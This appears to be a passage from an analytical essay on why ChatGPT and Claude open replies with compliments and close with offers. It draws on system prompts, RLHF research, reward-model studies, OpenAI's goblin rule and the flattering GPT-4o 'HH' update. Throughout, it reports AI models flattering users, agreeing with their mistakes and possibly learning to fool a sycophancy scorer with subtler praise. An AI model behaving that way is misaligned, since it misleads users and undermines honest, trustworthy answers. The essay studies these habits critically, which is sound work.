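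ChatGPT can also use several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each message to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending partly on how hard the question is. The API gave developers direct access to the reasoning model. Suppose ChatGPT sends 70% of questions to a fast model that compliments users in 12% of replies, and the rest to a reasoning model that does so in 4%, for an overall rate of 9.6%. A researcher who compared ChatGPT with the reasoning model in the API would wrongly conclude that the app had more than doubled the rate of compliments, when the difference came entirely from the routing.

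OpenAI also trains the router partly on which responses people prefer. If people prefer the model that flatters them, the router could send them to it more often, even if nobody planned this.

Memory and personality settings can also change how ChatGPT responds. A user who once told it that they were nervous about their writing may get more encouragement months later. A researcher can avoid this by using a new account with default settings, but most people don't use the app that way.

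The published prompt may not match the one in the app. Anthropic publishes the version for chats with web search turned off, so a tester should at least turn search off.

The difference measured between the app and the API can depend on the length of the conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o initially reinforced delusions and escalated the drama more through the API than in ChatGPT, but the two had converged after about 15 turns. A comparison would have shown a large difference if it used only opening questions, but almost none if it used only the last few turns. Compliments might follow a different pattern, but a rule in the system prompt could also become less effective as a conversation gets longer.

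Finally, models can change between tests. The same researchers ran 14 opening messages through GPT-5's API in October 2025 and compared the results with August results for the same messages from SpiralBench, a benchmark by their co-author Sam Paech. In August, harmful behaviour was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had reversed. Someone who tested the API in August and the app in October might have credited the app with an improvement that had also happened in the API. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by submitting each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other.

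### The bare API is not the model's natural state

The company has already done most of its work on a model by the time developers can use it through the bare API. Without post-training, the model might follow a question about eggs with more questions about eggs. If the bare API produces compliments in 40% of replies, they come at least partly from the company's choices about examples, ratings and rewards. We can't tell from the replies whether the company made those choices to get compliments or for some other reason.

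Companies can add instructions to the API as well. If the leaked GPT-5 text with the "oververbosity" setting is genuine, OpenAI was steering the length of replies even for developers who had written no system prompt.

A company may also offer more than one version of a model through its API. OpenAI had a GPT-5 version that it described as pointing to the model then used in ChatGPT, and Kirgis and colleagues chose it for that reason. Most business customers used other versions. Researchers can use the chat version to isolate the effect of the app's prompt, but they need the other versions to study what businesses get.

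### Why a company might leave a habit in the API

A company that suppresses compliments in its app but not in its API may simply expect API customers to write their own instructions. A business that teaches seven-year-olds to read may want a model that praises them, while a law firm can add one sentence to stop the praise. If the company removed the tendency to compliment from the model itself, it would make that choice for both customers.

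Changing the model also takes more work than changing the system prompt. OpenAI calls system prompts "easy to modify" but says they have less effect than changes in post-training. A retrained model needs new tests, and it may disrupt software that customers built around the old one. Some model names in the API include a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, so that customers can keep using the same version.

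The company could have a financial motive for flattery in the API too, because customers generally pay by the amount of text. Each needless compliment earns the company a fraction of a cent, and each accepted offer of further help earns more. But many API requests come from programs, such as software that sorts invoices, where there is nobody for flattery to persuade to come back. The customer may well complain about paying for the extra words.

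For these reasons, a habit that survives in the API for a few months is weak evidence of what the company wants. The API's behavior is better evidence once the company has trained new models. If the bare API rate stays near 40% for the next two models while the prompt keeps the app at 10%, the company is probably tolerating the habit in its models and hiding it from its own users. If the rate falls to 12% in the next model, the company has probably trained most of the compliments out, though outsiders would still have to rule out a change made for some other purpose.

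## Experiments on where the habits come from and whether instructions stop them

Experiments on reward models can show how much flattery ordinary ratings produce when nobody has asked for any. Replies from the API without a system prompt don't reveal why a company's training produced flattery.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose people compare pairs of replies that are identical except that one opens with a compliment, and they pick the complimentary one 55% of the time. Most of them would probably say the compliment made no difference. A reward model trained on their choices would still learn to score complimentary replies a little higher, and developers would then train the chatbot on those scores.

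Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how training magnifies such a preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training that uses a reward model's scores.) In their idealised version, training changes the probability of each reply y as follows:

P(y after training) ∝ P(y before training) × e^(β × r(y))

Here r(y) is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. In the most common type of reward model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to the other. If people prefer complimentary replies 55% of the time, those replies therefore score higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20.

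The table applies this formula to a hypothetical model that opens 10% of its replies with a compliment before this training, assuming that compliments don't otherwise affect the scores.

| Raters who prefer the compliment | Compliments after training, β = 10 | Compliments after training, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% | 45% | 86% |

A company could decide that a 55% preference for compliments hardly matters and end up with a model that compliments nearly everyone. The same training almost eliminates compliments if 55% of raters prefer the plain reply. This training can only amplify compliments that the model already gives, so the habit has to start somewhere else, such as in the example replies that the model learned from earlier.

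Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which real training doesn't have. A real reward model may also learn things that the raters' choices don't support.

### What people and reward models prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2023, provides the best-known early evidence that people's choices favour sycophancy, in the form of agreement rather than compliments. As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma's team allowed for truthfulness and other qualities.

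Shapira and colleagues also measured how publicly available reward models score agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

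So on most questions the scores favoured the correction. To check whether these scores predicted what a chatbot would do, the researchers had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction.

Reward models differ widely in how often they favor a user's wrong suggestion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where they preferred the right answer, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong one. They switched to the wrong answer between 11.7% and 86.9% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The researchers also tried to remove the tendency by editing the models' internal activity. This cut one model's rate of switching from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions,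 but raised a different model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on another. A developer who sincerely tries to make a model agree less with users can therefore make it agree more by accident.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing compliments. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For each one, they had a language model write two versions of a reply, one more sycophantic, and tried to keep everything else the same. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the more sycophantic version praises the user's "insightful question". Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which reply won.

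People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models trained on a large public collection of preferences chose it about as often or somewhat less. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

This complicates the usual explanation that chatbots flatter people because people like it. In this experiment, people on average had no preference for flattery or against it, while the chatbots favored it. A company that saves money by having a language model score its training replies could end up with far more flattery than human raters would have asked for.

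The experiment can't rule out a slight human preference, though. With 100 pairs, a result of 50% is compatible with a true preference from about 40% to 60%, and the table above shows how much a preference of 55% could matter. The people were also judging compliments addressed to somebody else, whereas ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own questions and may be more easily swayed by compliments. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture about agreement, which they did not test. They expect training to produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that share it.

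Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for preferences without specifying them in advance. They trained a program to find recurring differences between paired replies in seven datasets, had a language model describe each difference, and calculated how it affected a reply's chance of being preferred. In one dataset, replies that put things optimistically and left out criticism were preferred 12 percentage points more often. In another, made from Reddit votes, replies that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance were preferred 10 points more often.

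Both of these would push a model towards telling people pleasant things, though neither is the same as "Great question!" The researchers adjusted for length, since people often favour longer replies. They caution that the features may not have caused people's choices, but a model can learn from a correlation even if they didn't.

### Closing offers and missing comparisons

Researchers have paid much less attention to opt-in offers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test them, and the selection of preferences that Movva and colleagues print includes none about them. In the nearest result, from one dataset, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions won 7 points more often. These raters disliked questions that replaced an answer, and whoever wrote OpenAI's August 2025 ban on closing offers seems to have disliked them too. The raters might have felt differently about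 an offer at the end of a complete answer.

Offers may also persist because raters rarely choose between a reply with an offer and one without. Movva and colleagues point out that comparisons can measure a preference only if the paired replies differ in the relevant way. Suppose a model ends 95% of its replies with an offer, and a company shows people random pairs of these replies. Only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the pairs will have an offer in one reply but not the other, so even raters who find the offers tiresome have few chances to penalise them.

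If a habit appeared in half of the replies, 50% of the pairs would differ. A habit can therefore become harder to remove through ordinary ratings as it becomes more common. The company could address this by deliberately collecting pairs in which only one reply contains an offer, but someone would first have to notice the problem and think it worth paying to fix. The offers could appear and persist without anyone having wanted longer conversations.

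### The goblin rule

In April 2026, people found an odd rule in the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it in full. OpenAI told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that OpenAI had posted the text on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it was clearly authentic.

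Someone who read this rule the way Willison reads system prompts would infer that GPT-5.5 kept bringing up goblins, and that people at OpenAI had noticed and wanted it to stop. OpenAI then published its own explanation, which outsiders could compare with this inference.

The inference was right on all three points. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt this personality by rewarding a playful style. It later discovered that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other replies to the same task.

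The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. As these mentions became more common in training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training may have reinforced the habit by using the models' own replies as examples.

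In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added the rule to the prompt. That rule is almost exactly what Breunig means by a hotfix.

It would have been hard to guess from the prompt that OpenAI had wanted and rewarded the playfulness that produced the goblins, though it had not wanted the goblins themselves. A reward for being encouraging could produce compliments in the same way, and they could spread to users who had never asked for encouragement.

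OpenAI had also known about the goblins for months. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated in November 2025 and found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch. The company did not find this especially alarming, and it traced the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore tolerated the habit before trying to remove it, which nobody could have learned from the rule in Codex.

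The goblins are an easy case because OpenAI had no obvious way to make money from them. For the same reason, they don't help estimate how often companies forbid habits that they profit from. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself, although a company inventing a story to protect its reputation would probably have chosen a less embarrassing one.

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the rule, so anyone with access to that version could count how often it mentions goblins with and without the rule. The company's post gives no such counts, so it is unclear how well the rule worked.

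OpenAI's post also quotes its instructions for the Nerdy personality, which begin by describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The leaked ChatGPT prompt that Zei33 posted ends with a description of the same mentor. This match makes the leaked prompt more credible, unless the wording came from OpenAI's post. The match also confirms that the mentor, with its instruction to close by broadening the discussion, was an optional personality and not the default.

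### Training flattery out of GPT-5

In the GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 specifically to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's replies in conversations like those people have with ChatGPT for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. It then compared the new models with the latest version of GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that might provoke a sycophantic reply.

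| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

OpenAI also compared GPT-5's fast model with GPT-4o in early tests on real users. The GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

If these figures are roughly right, OpenAI removed most of the sycophancy it measured by training against it. The results from real users are more convincing than those from a fixed set of messages, which a company can choose to suit its model, but OpenAI called the real-user results preliminary. If OpenAI measured sycophancy with the same kind of scoring it had used in training, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer, for example by dropping phrases the scorer recognised as flattery and keeping subtler ones. The two models may also have had different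 system prompts in ChatGPT, which could account for some of the difference.

The system card reports a single sycophancy score and doesn't separate compliments from agreement with false or harmful claims, so opening compliments could have fallen by 90% while agreement fell by much less.

The same section of the card does not mention closing offers. OpenAI published the card on 7 August 2025, the date on the leaked ChatGPT prompt that banned such offers but had no rule against flattery. This fits the hotfix account well. OpenAI had trained the new model against sycophancy and may have felt it no longer needed the rule it had given GPT-4o. It had apparently not dealt with closing offers in training, so it banned them in the prompt.

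### Forbidding words and forbidding agreement

OpenAI gives no figures for its claim that system prompts have less effect than post-training. The effect of a prompt probably depends on what the developer asks for.

A ban on opening compliments is relatively easy to follow, because the model only has to avoid a familiar kind of sentence at the start of its reply, which takes no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a user writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia, so how far is the capital from Melbourne?" A model that follows the ban will leave out "Great question!" But it will correct the mistake only if it has learned that the capital is Canberra and tends to point out users' errors. An instruction to be honest may strengthen that tendency, but it can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

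A fair test of an instruction should therefore count both compliments and agreement with mistakes in the same replies. For example, a researcher might send a model 200 questions that each contain a mistake. Without the instruction, the model might open with a compliment 80 times and go along with the mistake 60 times. With the instruction, those counts might fall to 10 and 58. If the researcher counted only compliments, the instruction would look very effective, even though users would be almost as likely to come away misinformed.

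Results like these would be unsurprising, given how separate Vennemeyer and colleagues found praise and agreement to be inside a model.

A whole system prompt can make a model side with people more or less readily. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the circulating app prompts made Claude Opus 4.6 less sycophantic and GPT-5.3 Instant more so. But these prompts were thousands of words long, and the tests could not show which lines caused these changes.

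Some users believe the phrasing of an instruction matters too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes one user who compares ChatGPT to a toddler who hears "don't do X" and notices only the X, and who recommends giving the model a list of acceptable openings instead. Another user found that starting an instruction with "Be" instead of "You are" made ChatGPT sound like a robot.

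These are anecdotes, but they would be easy to test. If the first user is right, a list of forbidden phrases alone makes a poor rule. In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic followed its ban on compliments with an instruction to respond directly, and OpenAI paired its ban on offers with an instruction to take the obvious next step. Both companies may have learned that a ban needs to come with an instruction about what to do instead.

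### Complaints on Reddit

Noshin and colleagues studied what people on the r/ChatGPT forum wrote about sycophancy between 1 July and 31 December 2025. They searched for 73 keywords and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users. They then read selected discussions closely and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

The users complained about both habits. One was tired of being told at the start of a reply that they had asked exactly the kind of technical question that separates knowing React, a programming tool, from truly understanding it. Others mentioned predictable endings such as "Would you like me to...", which some saw as an attempt to keep people engaged.

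The study covers the right months for checking whether closing offers continued after OpenAI's ban, but it can't settle the question. About a fifth of the period came before 7 August, the date of both the leaked ban and GPT-5's release, and the researchers don't date their quotations. However, one person complained about ChatGPT 5's "do you want me to" follow-ups. That person had presumably used GPT-5, so the complaint is fairly good evidence that somebody still met such offers after the launch.

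It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT made the offers despite the ban. A copy of the prompt dated 24 August no longer had the ban where it used to be, so the person may have been using ChatGPT after OpenAI removed it. The researchers also paraphrased the quotations for privacy, so the phrase may not be exactly what the user wrote. And since they searched for complaints and discussions about sycophancy, the study can't show how often ChatGPT made offers or whether the rate changed. That would take a random sample of dated replies from before and after 7 August, with a record of which model wrote each one.

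Someone on the forum also argued that OpenAI had built sycophancy into ChatGPT on purpose, citing the leaked instruction to GPT-4o to match the user's vibe. This inference is probably wrong. OpenAI has denied that the line caused the flattery. The instruction shows that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to adapt to people's tone, but inferring a plan to flatter them requires further assumptions about OpenAI's motives.

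### When a habit persists

If a chatbot keeps complimenting people after its developer has told it not to, the instruction may be too weak, other training may be pushing the model towards compliments, or the company may not care enough to do more. The goblin habit shows why a few months of persistence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI noticed the habit in November 2025 and was still adding a rule against it the following April, even though by then it had found the cause and changed its training. If a company's new model is already in training, an unwanted habit may last for one more generation.

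After two or three generations, a company can less convincingly blame a weak instruction, since it has had time to use a stronger tool. Shapira and colleagues show that a developer can stop training from amplifying a habit by subtracting a penalty from the score of every reply that shows it. In the invented example where 55% of raters prefer compliments, a penalty of 0.20 would keep compliments at 10%, and a larger penalty would reduce them. The researchers consider this relatively straightforward if the developer can reliably detect the habit.

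Detecting agreement with a false belief is difficult because somebody has to know what is true, and people often only hint at what they believe. A program can find most opening compliments by checking one sentence. So if a model still says "Great question!" after two years of rules against it, its developer is more likely to have given the problem low priority than if the model still accepts people's mistakes. A model might learn to give compliments that the program misses, such as praising a question for separating real experts from beginners, but outsiders could look for that change in form.

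A company may also hold back from training against flattery because the retraining has drawbacks. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models to penalize sycophantic replies, the models' overall performance hardly changed, but their choices about sycophancy differed from human judges' slightly more often, in 44.4% of cases instead of 40.6%. The models had already chosen the sycophantic reply less often than people did, and the retraining widened that gap.

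Some users would miss the warmth. In the Reddit study, positive feeling about sycophancy and similar behaviour appeared in about 9.96% of the discussions, and serious concern in about 9.46%. The word lists behind these figures are crude, but the forum does not show a unanimous demand for less praise. A company may reduce compliments but tolerate some because it thinks they benefit some people, without trying to keep anyone talking.

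Closing offers are harder to judge because little is known about what companies have done to train them out. OpenAI scored its models for sycophancy, trained them on the scores and published a large improvement. It could have done the same for closing offers, which are about as easy to detect as opening compliments. If it never has, the offers have probably persisted because the company cared less about removing them than about reducing sycophancy.

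## What developers have said and decided about flattery and closing offers

In March 2026 OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in closing offers, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". It did not say whether it had retrained the model or edited the system prompt. Either way, OpenAI was admitting that ChatGPT often ended replies like this and that it considered the habit a fault. "If you want, I can" was one of the seven phrases in the leaked ban of August 2025, so seven months later the habit had either survived the ban or come back.

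The announcement and the update are separate pieces of evidence. A company that liked teasers could easily make an announcement and change very little. Giving up a version of the model that users prefer is harder, so a decision to do that is stronger evidence of what the company wants. But outsiders usually learn about such decisions from the company's own statements. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an unusually good case to study because OpenAI published two accounts of it and journalists later interviewed the company's employees.

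### How GPT-4o became more flattering

When OpenAI released the update on 25 April, it told users that GPT-4o was now "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". It did not mention compliments. Offering to take the next step is an obvious way for a chatbot to be proactive, so OpenAI may have wanted more closing offers even if it did not want more flattery.

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, four days later. The company admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had ended up with replies that were supportive but disingenuous. In a second account, on 2 May, it said it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI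 believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering reply −1 point and the thumbs data gives it +2. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs data has the rest, the reply scores −0.7, and training makes flattery rarer. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the same reply scores +0.2, and training makes flattery more common, even if nobody decided to reward compliments.

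OpenAI has also released updates without knowing exactly what it had changed. In August 2024 it said that users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, but that it could not yet describe in detail how the replies differed. A model updated this way can develop a habit before anyone at the company has identified it.

By April 2025, though, some people at OpenAI were calling the problem sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four unnamed employees said that people preferred the version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It was too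 eager to keep the conversation going and praised people extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but the people who approved the release heard only that something was wrong with the tone. The difference matters because OpenAI could have tolerated the sycophancy only if it knew about it.

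According to both versions, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores and happy users. It released HH and later said this was "the wrong call".

### Unwanted or tolerated?

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Closest reading of the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Released the previous version, called GG | Unclear, because OpenAI may not have noticed it |
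| 24–25 April | Released HH despite the testers' doubts | Tolerated, if the people in charge understood the warning |
| 27–28 April | Changed the system prompt and began withdrawing HH | Unwanted |
| After the rollback | Returned users to GG | Partly tolerated |
| 7 August | Launched GPT-5 after training it against sycophancy | Unwanted |

If the people who approved HH did not understand the warning, they were careless rather than tolerant of sycophancy. But OpenAI can't blame everything on a vague warning. It acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and it already had a written rule against it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was under way at the time, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

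OpenAI replaced HH, a very flattering model, by returning to GG, which its own chief executive also found too flattering. Sam Altman wrote after the HH episode that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding, though they don't attribute this to anyone. If they are right, OpenAI disliked the flattery but accepted some of it to keep those gains, at least until it had a better model.

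The rollback doesn't rule out that OpenAI had wanted flattery all along and had gone too far. HH had become an embarrassment by then, and a company that wanted subtler flattery would also have withdrawn it. GPT-5 is better evidence that OpenAI wanted less flattery. By OpenAI's preliminary measurements, GPT-5's fast model gave sycophantic replies about 70% less often than GPT-4o, a much bigger reduction than OpenAI needed to escape ridicule. The change also upset some users, who complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend.

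### "Good question" comes back

OpenAI soon responded to those complaints, announcing in August 2025 that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI told users to expect "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery".

OpenAI announced that it wanted some praise at the start of replies, such as "Good question," so its intention here doesn't have to be inferred from a prompt.

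OpenAI's distinction between a genuine touch and flattery is reasonable but would need testing. Suppose a researcher sends ChatGPT 100 good questions and 100 poor ones. If it compliments 30 of the good ones and 5 of the poor ones, the compliments carry some information and OpenAI's description is fair. If the numbers are 30 and 28, ChatGPT is flattering people, even if the compliments are modestly worded.

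OpenAI added that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures in the announcement. The claim could be true even if compliments had tripled, because a test that measures agreement with false statements might not detect compliments. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in replies where it hadn't before. This is one person's impression, and "Great question!" is slightly stronger than OpenAI's example, but the complaint fits what one would expect if the model had learned to compliment people without learning when to do so.

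OpenAI's prompt of April 2025 banned "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", which left room for earned praise, while Anthropic's rule for Claude 4 was much stricter. A reader could easily have taken OpenAI's wording as a ban on all praise, and would then have been surprised by the change announced in August.

OpenAI may have reversed itself again since. A guide to a leaked ChatGPT prompt from March 2026 lists a rule against praising questions. If the guide is accurate, OpenAI went from adding "Good question" to forbidding it in about seven months. It changed course on emojis even faster, announcing in January 2025 that GPT-4o was using them more enthusiastically and in March that it was using fewer. A rule about style is therefore good evidence of what the company wanted from one model at one time, but it may be weak evidence of what the company will want from the next.

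### Letting users choose the warmth

Altman said in August 2025 that the real solution was to let people customize ChatGPT, BGR reports. OpenAI already offered personalities such as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. It added others in November, including Friendly, Efficient and Candid, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). By January 2026 users could also adjust how warm ChatGPT was and how often it used emojis.

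If a user chooses a friendly personality and gets compliments, both OpenAI and the user intended them, so it would be strange to treat them as a trick. The default matters more to the argument about intentions, because many people never open the settings, and someone who has never heard of the warmth setting hasn't chosen how warm the responses are.

OpenAI has also kept changing the default. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, in what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update". Nineteen days later it updated the same model to be more measured. These changes don't necessarily conflict, since a chatbot can be conversational about a holiday and measured about a diagnosis. But the first change confirms that OpenAI uses system prompts to add warmth as well as to restrain it, so looking only at the instructions that restrain warmth would give a lopsided picture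 of what the company wants.

### OpenAI's written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In spring 2025 it already contained a passage on sycophancy, which Fortune quotes. OpenAI wrote that the assistant exists to help people rather than "flatter them or agree with them all the time". It also wrote that when someone asks for criticism of their work, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board and give constructive feedback rather than hand out praise.

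HH broke this rule within weeks or months after OpenAI wrote it. The company concedes that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged such behaviour and that OpenAI's tests were not broad enough to catch it. A company can sincerely write a rule and still undermine it in training, and a cynical company could have written the same passage, so the rule alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes root-level rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, from defaults that users or developers can change. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section on respecting people's ties to the real world. It discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, so a business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models is not supposed to be able to turn this protection off.

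The behaviour reported around that time fell somewhat short of the new rule. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate predates the rule and doesn't show whether the chatbot encouraged the attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab found GPT-5 much better than its predecessor in simulated mental-health crises, but still weak in responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

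OpenAI has made two other commitments that apply to the company as well as its models. In a March 2026 post about the Model Spec, it said it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It also promised never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity.

The promise about system messages is unusually easy to check, at least when a prompt leaks. An authentic ChatGPT prompt that asked the model to agree with people's mistakes to please them would break the promise. The leaked prompts described earlier contain no such request, though they may be incomplete. The promise does not obviously cover compliments or closing offers, because a reply can be objective and still begin with "Good question".

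The commitment on time is harder to check because it depends on what counts as beneficial. Suppose ChatGPT offers to turn a recipe into a shopping list, and the user accepts and spends two more minutes in the app. OpenAI could fairly count those minutes as beneficial. It could also count the two minutes somebody spends getting a haircut tip out of a teaser, since the person did eventually get the tip. The commitment ought to exclude teasers like the ones OpenAI reduced in March 2026, but they appeared while the "No other objectives" section, added in September 2025, was in force. OpenAI may not have noticed them, or may not have considered them a violation.

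OpenAI now has a way to measure this kind of gap. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which they call a "north star" that OpenAI is still working towards. If OpenAI published separate scores for praise, agreement and closing offers with each new model, those scores would be much better evidence than the rules themselves.

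### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic has trained Claude on its written principles. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got the model to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. As Willison reports, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had used that document in training.

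Anthropic published the full version in January 2026 and called it Claude's constitution. It is more than ten times as long as the published Opus 4.5 prompt. Anthropic writes that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement with Claude or their reliance on it. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, Claude can simply write code for someone who asks for it and doesn't want to learn programming. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also caring that the person has other people to turn to.

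This standard also makes sense for closing offers. On reflection, most people would probably not mind Claude asking whether they wanted a table, but they might mind learning that it had held back half of the answer to get them to write again.

Some of the rules Anthropic deleted from its prompts may have become unnecessary after it trained models on the constitution. The dates leave some doubt, because Askell confirmed this training for Opus 4.5, but the rule on flattering openers was already missing from the Sonnet 4.5 prompt in September 2025. Anthropic may have trained Sonnet 4.5 on an earlier draft of the constitution.

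Claude does not always meet the standard. In a 2026 study, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. According to the results Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

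These figures count praise and agreement together, so they don't show how often Claude opened with a compliment. A classifier can also misjudge a conversation about faith, where declining to argue may be tact rather than sycophancy. The figure for relationships is more worrying. The audit by Wang and colleagues, which used a different measure, also found that Claude often took the writer's side in a quarrel when it shouldn't have.

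Anthropic voluntarily published a number that makes its product look bad, and its decision to measure sycophancy at all suggests that someone there wants less of it. But having published the study, the company can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem if it persists.

### What OpenAI measures

On 4 August 2025, three days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI responded to the suspicion that it wants to keep people talking. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not aim to hold people's attention. It said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people have done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

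The reminders are a small decision that supports the statement, since a company that wanted the longest possible sessions would not interrupt them. OpenAI's marketing also supports it. When the company launched GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it promised "less back and forth" and results that needed fewer turns.

But in the same statement OpenAI said that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Yet according to the four employees, people were more likely to come back to HH each day, and OpenAI withdrew HH within days because it flattered them. People may return more often because a chatbot has become more pleasing, so return visits alone don't show that it has become more useful.

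Compliments and closing offers affect different metrics, so it also matters which one a company watches. Suppose 1,000 people use ChatGPT on Monday. If every reply ended with an offer, those people might send twice as many messages, but they would still count as 1,000 daily users. To increase daily users, the company needs more of them to come back on Tuesday. A chatbot that makes people feel clever might achieve this more reliably than one that keeps offering to make them a table.

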